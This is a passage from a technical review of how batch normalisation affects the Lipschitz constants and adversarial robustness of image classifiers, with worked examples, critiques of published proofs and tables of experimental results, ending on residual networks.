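The mechanism is easiest to see with two channels that always have the same value on the training data, x₁ = x₂, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each layer rotates the pair by 30 degrees, which gives

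0.866·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ and 0.866·x₂ − 0.5·x₁.

On the training data, these two signals have standard deviations of 1.366 and 0.366. An input of (1, 1) becomes (1.366, 0.366), and batch normalisation divides by the standard deviations to give (1, 1) again. The layer therefore has no net effect on the training data.

With an input of (1, 1.001), however, the two channels differ by 0.001, and each layer doubles that difference. It is about 1 after ten layers and would be about 1,000 after twenty. The Lipschitz constant of a network with m layers is at least 2^m, or about a million for twenty layers. The rotation preserves the length of every vector, so the growth comes from the second channel's multiplier of 1/0.366, or 2.7.

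The proof by Soleymani and colleagues uses the same effect on a whole batch. They write the batch as a square matrix X with one row per example and one column per channel. In training mode, the layer divides each column by its length. Their main version does not subtract the mean, but an appendix extends the result to the usual version, which does, and to ReLU networks in which a fixed β of 2 keeps every signal positive. The construction has four steps.

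1. Choose a batch X whose columns are almost parallel. Its smallest singular value is tiny, so a matrix Y of lower rank lies very close to it.
2. Choose the weights one layer at a time so that normalisation pulls the columns of X further apart. On average a random rotation does this, so at least one rotation must do it.
3. Repeat for m layers, until the columns of X are nearly perpendicular. The columns of Y never get there, because rotating them and then rescaling each one cannot raise the rank of a matrix.
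4. Compare the two outputs. A matrix of lower rank always differs from a matrix with nearly perpendicular columns by at least a fixed amount.

The outputs therefore stay a fixed distance apart while the starting distance can shrink exponentially with depth, so the ratio between them grows exponentially.

The proof guarantees slow growth. With two channels, the guaranteed growth is less than 7% per layer, so the guaranteed Lipschitz constant after 50 layers is at most about 18. But this is only a lower bound for the worst choice of weights, and the 30-degree rotations above raise the constant far more.

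The parameter Lipschitz constant also grows exponentially. Soleymani and colleagues show this with the same construction, but they fix the input and write the two nearby batches into the first layer's weights. Their result is compatible with the theorem of Santurkar and colleagues, which compares the gradient with and without one added layer at a given setting of the weights. Their own result concerns the worst weights in a network with many such layers. For some training algorithms, the guaranteed bound on the number of steps grows as a power of the Lipschitz constant, so it can grow exponentially with the number of weights in deep normalised networks.

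### How both results can be true

Than's theorem and the theorem by Soleymani and colleagues are compatible. The first gives an upper bound for fixed statistics, which is small only if every channel entering a normalisation layer varies a lot. The second gives a lower bound for a network with specially chosen weights, in which some channels vary very little. In the two-channel example, Than's formula gives a factor of 2.8 per layer, or 2.7 with the lemma corrected, and the true growth of 2 per layer is consistent with both bounds.

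The two theorems also concern different modes. Than treats the mean and variance as fixed, as in inference mode. Soleymani and colleagues measure how the outputs of a whole batch respond when the batch changes, and the mean and variance change with it. Their theorem does not directly describe a deployed network that processes one image with stored statistics.

The mechanism can still carry over. The two-channel example works with stored statistics and needs only training data in which the channels move together. Folding the layer into the weights shows that a unit gets large effective weights when it responds to a direction in which the data barely vary, and the example is the extreme case of this. It is unclear how close trained networks come to this case. Their channels are often correlated, but training may not choose weights that amplify the differences between channels in layer after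 layer.

Soleymani and colleagues built the two-channel network by searching over rotation angles at each layer. For their chosen pair of batches, the ratio of output change to input change grew exponentially with depth. For random pairs of nearby batches, both the median ratio and the 95th percentile stayed almost flat. This limits what the theorem implies about ordinary noise, but it is less reassuring about attacks, because an attacker looks for the worst direction.

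### How much one layer can amplify

The amplification in the example depends on the angle of rotation. At 30 degrees each layer doubles the difference between the channels, and at 40 degrees it multiplies it by 5.8. At 45 degrees the second signal is proportional to x₂ − x₁, which is zero on all the training data, so without the constant ε batch normalisation would divide by zero and even a single layer would have no finite Lipschitz constant.

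With ε, the constant is finite. Roulet and Harchaoui (2020) prove in *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* that a batch normalisation layer in training mode, without γ, has a constant of at most 2/√ε, or about 630 for the common choice ε = 0.00001. Their proof already implies a tighter bound of about 1.1/√ε, but it adds the sizes of two terms that have opposite signs. Subtracting them lowers the bound to 1/√ε, or about 316. This is the exact constant, because the layer reaches it when a channel has the same value for every example in the batch.

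A batch normalisation layer's Lipschitz constant has the same upper bound in training mode as in inference mode, 316 times the largest |γ|. Few channels in a trained network should come near this bound, since a channel that never varies carries no information about the data. But a proof that relies on ε alone must still allow a factor of 316 for every normalisation layer.

### From a large constant to a wrong answer

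A large Lipschitz constant does not by itself imply that a classifier makes mistakes, because the margin may be large too. Soleymani and colleagues address this in their construction by adding a final linear layer of norm 1 that places the decision boundary halfway between the two outputs. The classifier then gives one batch a clearly positive score and the other a clearly negative one, while the distance between the two batches shrinks exponentially with depth.

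This is a real adversarial example, but it differs from the usual kind because the classifier gives a single score to the whole batch. The attacker therefore changes the batch as a whole, rather than one image in an otherwise fixed batch. The final layer is also designed around the pair. The theorem proves that batch normalisation can cause this failure, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does so in practice.

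For these experiments, Soleymani and colleagues apply the idea of rank to single images. An image in one colour channel is a matrix of pixels, and any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. A few strong patterns account for most of a typical image in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10. The researchers' theory predicts that noise that adds new patterns will do more harm than noise that only changes the strengths of existing ones.

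They tested this on a ResNet56 (a 56-layer network with skip connections and batch normalisation) already trained on CIFAR-10. They compared four types of noise, scaled to the same total size before the pixel values were clipped to the valid range.

| Noise | What it does to the image | Number of significant patterns | Harm to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Changes every pixel independently | Rises strongly | Large |
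| Column | Shifts each column by its own random amount | Changes little, sometimes falls | Large |
| Row | Shifts each row by its own random amount | Changes little, sometimes falls | Large |
| Singular-value | Changes only the strengths of existing patterns | Changes little | Much smaller |

The result for singular-value noise fits the prediction. The row and column results fit less well, because these types of noise add at most one pattern and still do serious damage. They may do so because they point in directions the image did not contain, which is a looser condition than raising the rank. A simpler possible explanation is that singular-value noise keeps the image's own patterns and mostly changes their contrast, which a classifier may cope with whether or not it uses batch normalisation.

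The experiment also uses a different kind of matrix from the theorem's, with rows and columns that are positions within one image rather than examples and channels. Convolutions do not treat that image as a matrix to multiply by weights. Soleymani and colleagues do not state whether the ResNet56 ran in training or inference mode. Inference mode is standard for testing a trained network, and in that mode the statistics cannot respond to the noise as they do in the theorem.

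A comparison of small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with and without batch normalisation isolates its effect better. Under the same four types of noise, the networks with batch normalisation often stayed accurate at very low noise levels and then lost accuracy abruptly beyond a moderate level, while those without it declined more gradually. The difference was clearest on MNIST with pixel, row and column noise. This supports the view that batch normalisation affects sensitivity, but random noise is a weaker test than an attack, and the comparison does not show that differences in rank are the cause.

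### Random networks before training

Batch normalisation also raises sensitivity at the start of training, when the weights are random. Soleymani and colleagues report that *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) showed that gradients in very wide normalised networks can grow exponentially with depth. The result applies to networks without skip connections.

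A short calculation for wide ReLU networks with large batches gives the rate. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the signals that enter a ReLU are roughly normal with variance 1. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero, which lowers the variance to (π − 1)/(2π), or 0.34. Suppose that the next layer's random weights multiply the squared length of a small disturbance by v on average. They multiply the variance of the signals by v too, so the next normalisation divides squared lengths by 0.34·v. The ReLU after it then removes about half of the disturbance's squared length. In total, each layer multiplies the squared length by

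v·(1/(0.34·v))·(1/2) ≈ 1.47.

The disturbance itself grows by a factor of 1.21 per layer, or about 14,000 over 50 layers. The scale of the weights, v, cancels, so smaller initial weights do not reduce this growth. Without batch normalisation, engineers can choose the initial scale so that the growth factor is 1.

The growth occurs because the ReLU removes about two thirds of the variance in the signals but only half of the squared length of a small disturbance. Normalisation then restores the signals to full variance and enlarges the disturbance with them. Without the ReLU, the same calculation gives a factor of 1. Of the networks Yang and colleagues analysed, linear ones had the slowest growth, although it could still be exponential.

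Meterez, Joudaki and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* that linear networks can avoid gradient explosion if the input batch has full rank. This result is the counterpart of the construction by Soleymani and colleagues, which borrows one of its main steps from this paper. Random rotations followed by normalisation tend to make the channels perpendicular over the batch. Once the channels are perpendicular and of equal length, a further rotation leaves their lengths unchanged, so normalisation no longer rescales them. Batches that are close to losing rank are still a risk, because the layers have to stretch small differences a long way before the channels become perpendicular.

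Sensitivity to the weights can look quite different in the same kind of random network. *Mean-Field Analysis of Batch Normalization* (Wei, Stokes and Schwab, 2019) estimates the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which for squared error measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, averaged over the data. Batch normalisation lowered this estimate considerably for values of the scale parameter γ up to about 3, so the paper's theory allows larger learning rates. In the experiments, networks with smaller γ reached a lower loss in the same number of passes through the data.

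However, their estimate is probably too low for deep networks. As printed, their formula for the backward signal divides by the mean square of the activations, while batch normalisation divides by the variance. ReLU outputs have a positive mean, so their mean square is larger than their variance, and the formula therefore misses the signal's growth by a factor of 1.47 per layer.

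## Are networks with batch normalisation easier to fool?

Image classifiers trained only on unaltered images are easier to fool with batch normalisation than without. With adversarial training, the result depends mainly on whether training uses adversarial images alone or mixes them with unaltered ("clean") ones. One possible explanation is that batch normalisation makes it easier to learn patterns that a tiny change can reverse. The experiments fit this better than the idea that out-of-date stored statistics are the cause, for which they give little support.

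### Networks trained on clean images

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained classifiers with and without batch normalisation and attacked them with 20 or more small gradient steps. They mostly used VGG networks, which were designed without batch normalisation, so removing it changes little else. For ImageNet, they used pretrained networks and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the five highest scores. They rescaled the images before attacking them, so the table gives the perturbations converted back to the usual scale of 0 to 255.

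| Network and data | Largest change per pixel | Clean accuracy without / with batch normalisation | Accuracy under attack without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN (photographed house numbers) | about 4 | 92.6% / 94.5% | 27.1% / 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | about 2 | 87.9% / 88.7% | 52.9% / 35.7% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | about 0.6 | 90.4% / 91.5% | 32.8% / 22.0% |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | about 8 | 98.0% / 97.9% | 66.7% / 22.9% |

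Batch normalisation barely changed clean accuracy, but it lowered accuracy under attack by 11 to 44 percentage points. The MNIST network had only one normalised layer, so this drop can occur without the exponential growth of gradients with depth that Yang and colleagues proved for stacks of normalised layers. Training the normalised networks with the larger learning rate that batch normalisation allows did not help. VGG networks of 8 to 13 layers were still 10 to 15 points less accurate under attack on CIFAR-10.

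Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the comparison for nine pairs of networks on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10. In every pair, the network with batch normalisation had higher clean accuracy but lower accuracy under all four attacks. Adding batch normalisation to a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 92.2% to 95.6% but lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 36.4% under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 1 out of 255.

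These tests mostly use tiny perturbations. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers fall to about 0% accuracy under perturbations of 8/255, so here batch normalisation only changes how small a perturbation can fool a network that has no real defence.

Results for random noise are less consistent. On a benchmark of 19 common kinds of image damage, the networks that Galloway and colleagues tested made more errors with batch normalisation than without it, under every type of noise and at every intensity. VGG13's accuracy under Gaussian noise was 64.5% without batch normalisation and 43.6% with it. Averaged over all 19 kinds of damage, though, the difference was only about 2 percentage points, and a wide residual network did better with batch normalisation on images with altered contrast, snow or spatter. Some ImageNet networks also handled noise better with batch normalisation.

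Because of that discrepancy, Galloway and colleagues checked whether misleading gradients could explain the ImageNet results. They made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on another. Networks without batch normalisation did 10 to 16 points better against examples made on a normalised VGG11 than normalised networks did against examples made on an unnormalised VGG11. They took this as support for the results of the direct attacks.

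But this comparison changes the source of the examples as well as the target. When the examples come from a VGG11 without batch normalisation, VGG13 classifies 37.8% of them correctly without batch normalisation and 42.9% with it. When they come from a normalised VGG11, VGG13 classifies 58.2% correctly without batch normalisation and 45.0% with it. In both cases, the VGG13 of the same kind as the source is easier to fool. Benz and colleagues also found that examples made on unnormalised networks transfer better. Examples made on an unnormalised ResNet50 fooled six target networks 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 74.2% for examples made on a normalised ResNet50. The transfer test is therefore weak evidence of which networks are more vulnerable.

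### Weight decay and the size of the image

If an attacker can change each of d pixels by up to ε, the total change can have a length of ε·√d. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples d and doubles that length, so larger images might make networks easier to fool. Earlier work predicted that vulnerability grows as √d at initialisation, and found that adversarial training mostly removes this dependence on d.

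Galloway and colleagues tested whether weight decay does the same. They enlarged MNIST images from 28 to 56 and 84 pixels across and trained networks that had two hidden layers, with batch normalisation on one layer or none. They used the same attack as in the last row of the table above.

| Image width | No weight decay, without / with batch normalisation | With weight decay, without / with |
|---|---|---|
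| 28 pixels | 66.7% / 22.9% | not reported |
| 56 pixels | 53.2% / 8.6% | 87.9% / 66.2% |
| 84 pixels | 47.6% / 6.1% | 87.9% / 65.1% |

Without weight decay, accuracy under attack fell as the images grew. With weight decay, it hardly changed between 56 and 84 pixels, with or without batch normalisation. Removing batch normalisation raised accuracy under attack by a further 22 points or so. Batch normalisation also lowered clean accuracy here, from 97.0% to 93.3% at 84 pixels.

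The weight decay affected these networks directly because most of their layers had no batch normalisation. In a network where every layer is normalised, decay on the raw weights mainly changes the effective learning rate, so the result may not carry over. Galloway and colleagues still recommend using weight decay instead of batch normalisation. The original batch normalisation paper had presented batch normalisation as a reason to use less regularisation.

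### Fragile features

Benz and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to the kind of features a network learns. Following earlier work, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes each image in the worst allowed way, and non-robust, or fragile, if it does not.

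Suppose a faint texture adds 0.01 to certain pixels in pictures of cats and subtracts 0.01 from the same pixels in pictures of dogs. The texture predicts the label, but an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.02 can turn the cat texture into the dog texture. The shape of the ears also predicts the label, and changing each pixel by 0.02 does not alter it much.

Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on data sets built to contain particular features, to find out which kind batch normalisation favours. In one set, only fragile features predicted the label. The network began to learn this set after about 25 passes through the data with batch normalisation, but never did better than chance (10%) without it.

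In another set, each image had the robust features of one class and the fragile features of another, such as classes 4 and 3. The normalised network first followed the robust features, reaching about 80% agreement with them within a few passes. Agreement then fell sharply, and the network eventually followed the fragile features instead. The network without batch normalisation followed the robust features throughout.

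These experiments are good evidence that batch normalisation helps networks learn fragile features. They are weaker evidence that it biases networks towards them, because a network that trains better in general will also learn more of the features that are hard to learn. Benz and colleagues accept that the two questions may be the same.

Layer, instance and group normalisation, which compute their statistics separately for each image, had a similar effect. The table gives the accuracy of two networks under an attack that could change the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.25.

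| Normalisation | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 28.0% |
| Batch | 9.2% | 19.5% |
| Instance | 10.8% | 13.7% |
| Layer | 7.2% | 17.4% |
| Group | 6.4% | 20.3% |

### Adversarial training gives conflicting results

In pure adversarial training, the network is trained only on adversarial images. In mixed training, the loss is a weighted sum of the losses on clean and adversarial images, usually with equal weights. Studies that seem to disagree about batch normalisation often differ in which type of training they use.

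*Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization* (Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner, 2021) found that batch normalisation helps pure adversarial training. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that removing it helps mixed training. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack. The first three rows are from the first paper and the last is from the second, which used a faster version of AutoAttack with two of its attacks.

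| Network and data | Largest change per pixel | Training images | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 8 | Adversarial only | 65.1%, 34.5% | 75.5%, 39.4% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 16 | Adversarial only | 55.8%, 21.3% | 66.4%, 24.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 16 | Mixed | 81.1%, 16.5% | 51.3%, 12.5% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 8 | Mixed | 74.1%, 9.4% | 59.3%, 6.2% |

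The two ResNet18 rows are the most informative because only the training images differ between them. Batch normalisation raised both accuracies when all the training images were adversarial and lowered both when they were mixed.

Sridhar and colleagues attribute the gains from batch normalisation in pure adversarial training to more stable training. Without it, the training loss had larger gradients and sharper curvature, and the distribution of signals in the deepest layers varied widely from batch to batch. The gains in clean accuracy grew with the size of the perturbation, from 10 points at 8/255 to 15 points at 16/255. On MNIST with the largest perturbations, training without batch normalisation collapsed, while the normalised network reached 94.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Small networks also benefited more than large ones. Benz and colleagues saw no effect of batch normalisation on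 robustness in pure adversarial training of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, perhaps because their training was already stable.

Wang and colleagues' main gain was in clean accuracy. Their network without batch normalisation reached 74.06%, only 2 points below a ResNet50 with ordinary training. Its advantage under attack was 9 points with 20 steps of PGD, but only 3 with AutoAttack, the stronger test.

Besides removing the normalisation layers, they also subtracted the mean from each unit's incoming weights and rescaled them to a fixed length. This limits the weights directly, as the max-norm constraint does for dropout networks, and could account for some of the gain. Sridhar and colleagues trained their plain convolutional network without weight decay, which may have put the version without batch normalisation at a disadvantage. But they trained their ResNet18 with weight decay, and batch normalisation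 still helped it in pure adversarial training.

Batch normalisation also helped interval bound propagation, a different kind of training. This method takes the range of values that each pixel could have under attack, works out the resulting range for every signal in the network, and trains on the worst scores that these ranges allow. Sridhar and colleagues found that batch normalisation raised the resulting certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 25.3% to 27.1% for pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255, and from 19.7% to 24.4% for changes of up to 10.

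Interval bound propagation uses both clean images and worst-case ranges, yet it did not suffer from the mixing. Sridhar and colleagues point out that its batch normalisation layers use the clean batch's mean and variance for both. The multiplier also scales the ranges. If a signal can lie between 1.8 and 2.2, a layer with γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 doubles the width of that range from 0.4 to 0.8. A large multiplier therefore directly raises the training loss, which is not guaranteed in ordinary training on clean images.

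### What goes wrong with mixed images

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, and that a single batch normalisation layer has difficulty estimating a mean and variance for the mixture. They gave the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for each kind of image. This works, but it changes two things at once: each kind of image gets its own stored statistics and its own learned γ and β.

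Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, separated the parts of batch normalisation for clean and adversarial images one at a time. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with equal weight on both kinds of image. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. If a network had separate parts for each kind of image, they tested it with the parts for adversarial images.

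| Mean and variance | γ and β | Changes up to 8 out of 255 | Changes up to 16 out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.1%, 7.0% | 93.7%, 0.5% |
| Separate | Shared | 85.5%, 43.0% | 55.9%, 10.6% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.9%, 44.6% | 60.0%, 23.4% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.8%, 46.2% | 61.8%, 23.1% |

Giving clean and adversarial images separate γ and β recovers nearly all the robustness, even though the images still share a mean and variance. Separate means and variances recover almost as much at a perturbation size of 8/255, but less than half at 16/255. So mixing these statistics is not the main obstacle to robustness, at least for the larger perturbations.

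Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that accuracy on clean images and robustness are two tasks that compete for the same weights. To support this, they kept a single, fully shared batch normalisation layer and penalised the difference between the network's predictions for a clean image and its adversarial version. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 16 out of 255 rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, and clean accuracy was 68.9%, higher than with the two separate layers.

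A weak attack can also make a network look much more robust than it is. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the fully shared network's accuracy was 49.8% under 10 steps of PGD but 7.0% under AutoAttack.

Wang and colleagues adopted the two-domain explanation, but one of their controls suggests that it explains only part of the clean accuracy they gained by removing normalisation. Instance normalisation computes statistics for each image separately, so it never mixes clean and adversarial images. In a 26-layer residual network on ImageNet, replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation raised clean accuracy from 52.7% to 56.8%, while removing normalisation raised it to 70.1%. But instance normalisation tends to reduce accuracy somewhat in ordinary training, so this control may understate the effect of mixing.

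It is also unclear why clean accuracy differed so much between the two CIFAR-10 studies. With mixed training at 16 out of 255, the normalised ResNet18 had a clean accuracy of 51.3% in Sridhar and colleagues' experiment and 93.7% in Zhang and colleagues'. Robustness was poor in both, but the training settings clearly matter.

### Adversarial training of the normalisation layers alone

In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then continued with adversarial training that updated only the batch normalisation layers, whose γ and β make up 0.15% of the network's parameters. They tested the result on 1,000 images using AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 8/255.

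| What adversarial training changed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Stored mean and variance only | 93.6% | 0.1% |
| γ and β only | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Mean, variance, γ and β | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| All weights, from scratch | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Updating the stored statistics alone gave no robustness. Updating them together with γ and β gave about 70% of the robustness of full adversarial training, even though the convolutions kept their weights from ordinary training. When the convolutions had random weights instead, the same procedure reached only 2.0%. Walter and colleagues conclude that an ordinarily trained network contains features that can support some robustness, and that the batch normalisation layers can suppress the fragile ones.

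They support this with the multipliers γ/√(σ² + ε), whose average in each layer fell by about 0.18. But this is an average of signed values, so it falls when a multiplier goes from 0.1 to −0.5, even though the channel becomes five times as sensitive. The layer's Lipschitz constant depends on the largest absolute value, so the lower average does not show that the constant decreased.

Zeise and Vlaar (2025), in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, take this design further. They apply adversarial training, or adversarial pre-training, to only part of the network and vary how the batch normalisation layers are optimised, to see how this interacts with other design choices. The work builds on evidence that layers contribute differently to robustness. According to Vlaar (2025), the batch normalisation layers usually hold less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters.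 This design can show how much robustness depends on γ and β, but not whether a network would do better without the layers.

### Shrinking the mean and variance

Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization in the Presence of Adversarial Attacks*, propose changing how a batch normalisation layer estimates the means and variances of many channels at once. James and Stein showed in 1961 that when estimating three or more means together, pulling all the estimates towards a common point gives a smaller total squared error on average than using the sample means.

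Let μ be the vector of the c channel means, s² its estimated variance, and n the number of values per channel, which is the batch size times the number of positions in the feature map. Ivolgina and colleagues replace μ and each channel's variance σ² by

μ′ = (1 − (c − 2)·s²/‖μ‖²)·μ and σ′² = (n/(n + 1))·σ² + k·V,

where V is the geometric mean of all the channels' variances and k is a small constant. With many channels, the largest k that their theory allows is about 4/n.

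They argue that shrinkage lowers the layer's Lipschitz constant, which is |γ|/√(σ² + ε) for one channel, because it always raises the variance estimate. By their formula, however, shrinkage raises the estimate only for channels whose variance is below about 4V, and slightly lowers it for the rest. The argument also compares layers with the same γ, and training can offset the change with a larger γ.

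The formula reduces the multiplier most for channels with low variance, which matter most for the Lipschitz constant. With a batch of 32 images and a 4 × 4 feature map, n = 512 and k is about 0.008. The multiplier then falls by about 0.3% for a channel with variance V and by a factor of about 9 for one with variance V/10,000. The term k·V works like a larger ε, which prevents the layer from greatly amplifying a channel that barely varies.

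The reported gains are large. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies of a ResNet-9 with a batch size of 64. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.03. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) is a single-step attack.

| Layer | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard batch normalisation | 81.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Shrunken mean only | 80.6% | 26.8% | 13.7% |
| Shrunken mean and variance | 80.8% | 43.3% | 32.1% |

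On Cityscapes, where the network labels every pixel of a street scene, shrinkage raised the score under the PGD attack from 1.8 to 10.4 out of 100.

The Lipschitz argument cannot explain the second row. In inference mode the layer only subtracts the mean, so changing the mean does not change the layer's slope. Either the shrunken mean changed what the network learned, or the attacks worked less well for another reason. Ivolgina and colleagues used no attack stronger than PGD, and PGD overstated robustness sevenfold in Zhang and colleagues' fully shared network. An accuracy of 32% without adversarial training would be surprising if it held under AutoAttack, since Walter and colleagues' full adversarial training reached 41.6%.

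The theory covers random disturbances with mean zero that are independent of the data, while an attacker chooses the disturbance to suit the image and the network. The printed proof for the mean also applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, so it doesn't establish that result even for random disturbances.

### Telling the explanations apart

Networks with batch normalisation may be easier to fool because an attack can change the distribution of their signals so that the stored mean and variance no longer fit. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) give the main evidence for this in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*. They found that the extra vulnerability disappears when the layers use the mean and variance of the test batch instead of the stored ones. Such a test could mislead if the attack was computed with the stored statistics, since it may then fail simply because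 the network uses different ones.

Several results count against shifted statistics:

- Walter and colleagues updated the stored statistics on adversarial images and gained no robustness.
- In Zhang and colleagues' network with two sets of layers, the γ and β from adversarial training gave 46.2% under AutoAttack with statistics from adversarial images and 46.6% with statistics recomputed on clean ones. The γ and β from the clean images gave at most 0.1% with either.
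- Random noise and adversarial perturbations of up to 16 out of 255 shifted the statistics of an ordinary ResNet18 by about the same amount. Accuracy was 86.6% under the noise and 0% under the attack.
- Layer, instance and group normalisation store no statistics, and they also make networks easier to fool.

The statistics still have to match the rest of the layer. When Zhang and colleagues combined the γ and β from adversarial training with the clean path's stored statistics, without recomputing those statistics, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.2% to 9.2%. This drop comes from a mismatch between parts of one network and has little to do with whether the images are adversarial.

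A larger Lipschitz constant and a reliance on fragile features are harder to separate, because one can produce the other. The cat texture changes by only 0.01 in either direction, so a network needs a slope of 100 along this pattern to turn the change into a score of +1 or −1. Batch normalisation provides this slope automatically, because a normalised unit that responds to a faint pattern gets large effective weights. Without it, training has to build up large weights step by step. This would explain why Benz and colleagues' network without batch normalisation learned nothing from fragile features alone.

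Batch normalisation could make networks easier to fool by encouraging them to use fragile features or by making any network steeper. The most useful experiments for distinguishing these explanations keep the layer and change the features available to the network. When Benz and colleagues trained normalised networks on images that contained mainly robust features, the direction of the loss gradient stayed almost the same under small random changes to the image, which they use as a sign of robustness. Pure adversarial training, which removes the benefit of fragile features, also removed the loss of robustness from batch normalisation in their experiments. In Sridhar and colleagues' experiments, batch normalisation improved robustness under this training. These results favour the fragile-features explanation, because a layer that made every network steep would make it fragile whatever features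 it learned.

Neither result rules out the possibility that networks use fragile features by having a larger Lipschitz constant. Benz and colleagues' measure compares only the directions of gradients, so a network with gradients 100 times larger everywhere would get the same score. The comparisons in this section also rely on accuracy under attack, which doesn't measure the Lipschitz constant directly. Testing the Lipschitz explanation directly would require measuring the Jacobian lower bound and the margins of the same architecture with and without batch normalisation, on both kinds of features.

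## Do skip connections lower the Lipschitz constant?

Skip connections do not reliably lower a network's Lipschitz constant. When a block's residual branch is small, the skip connection limits how much the block can shrink the distance between two inputs, which helps preserve signals and gradients in very deep networks. How much the block can stretch that distance still depends on the branch. In networks with batch normalisation, the branches usually start small, but there is little evidence about how steep they are after training.

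### What a single block can do

A residual block computes x + F(x). Suppose the branch F has Lipschitz constant L, and take two inputs x and y a distance d apart. The block's outputs differ by

(x − y) + (F(x) − F(y)).

The first term has length d and the second has length at most L·d. Their sum is longest when they point the same way and shortest when they point in opposite directions. The outputs are therefore at most (1 + L)·d apart and, if L is below 1, at least (1 − L)·d apart.

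Gouk and colleagues use the upper limit to extend the product bound to residual networks. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) proves both limits. If L is below 1, different inputs always produce different outputs, so the block has an inverse, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/(1 − L).

Simple branches can reach both limits. If F(x) = 0.1x, the block computes 1.1x, and if F(x) = −0.1x, it computes 0.9x. Both branches have Lipschitz constant 0.1 and weights of the same size, but the first block stretches every distance by 10% and the second shrinks it by 10%.

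If L is above 1, the same reasoning shows that the block's constant is at least L − 1. Adding a skip connection to a given branch therefore changes the constant by at most 1. The change can be a decrease. For example, the branch F(x) = −1.5x has constant 1.5, and with the skip connection the block computes −0.5x, which has constant 0.5. But if a branch has constant 1,000, the block's constant is between 999 and 1,001. A normalised branch can be that steep if it responds to a direction in which the training data barely vary.

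### Fifty blocks in a row

Small changes per block compound with depth. If 50 blocks each have a branch with L = 0.1, the network's constant is at most 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The network can also bring two inputs closer together, but the distance between them stays at least 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, times the original. A plain network of 50 layers, each with constant 0.1, has a constant of at most 10⁻⁵⁰, so its output hardly depends on its input. In this comparison, the skip connections raise the constant, which makes the network usable.

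Luo and colleagues give a bound that covers any arrangement of skip connections and shows where the 117 comes from. The bound multiplies the constants of the layers along each route from input to output, then adds up the products. Each residual block can be crossed through its branch or its skip connection, so 50 blocks have 2⁵⁰ routes. The route that uses only skip connections contributes 1. The 50 routes through exactly one branch contribute 0.1 each, or 5 in total. The 230,300 routes through exactly four branches together contribute the most, about 23. A plain network has only the route through all 50 branches, which contributes 10⁻⁵⁰.

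The figure of 117 assumes that every branch's output points in the same direction as the skip connection's. If each branch instead multiplies lengths by L and turns its input in a random direction, the two outputs are nearly perpendicular in a wide network. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a small disturbance then grows by a factor of about 1 + L² per block. The table compares this typical growth with the two limits for 50 blocks.

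| Constant of each branch | Smallest possible factor | Typical factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 34 million | 10¹⁵ |
| 1/√50, about 0.14 | 0.0005 | 1.64 | 745 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.28 | 117 |
| 1/50 | 0.36 | 1.01 | 2.7 |

The approach in the last row works at any depth. If a network has N blocks and each branch has constant 1/N, the upper bound (1 + 1/N)^N stays below e, about 2.72. Scaling the branches by 1/√N only controls the typical growth, which stays below 1.65. The worst-case bound still rises with depth, to about 3 × 10¹³ for 1,000 blocks. A network can therefore train well because its typical signals keep a reasonable size, and still have a very large Lipschitz constant.

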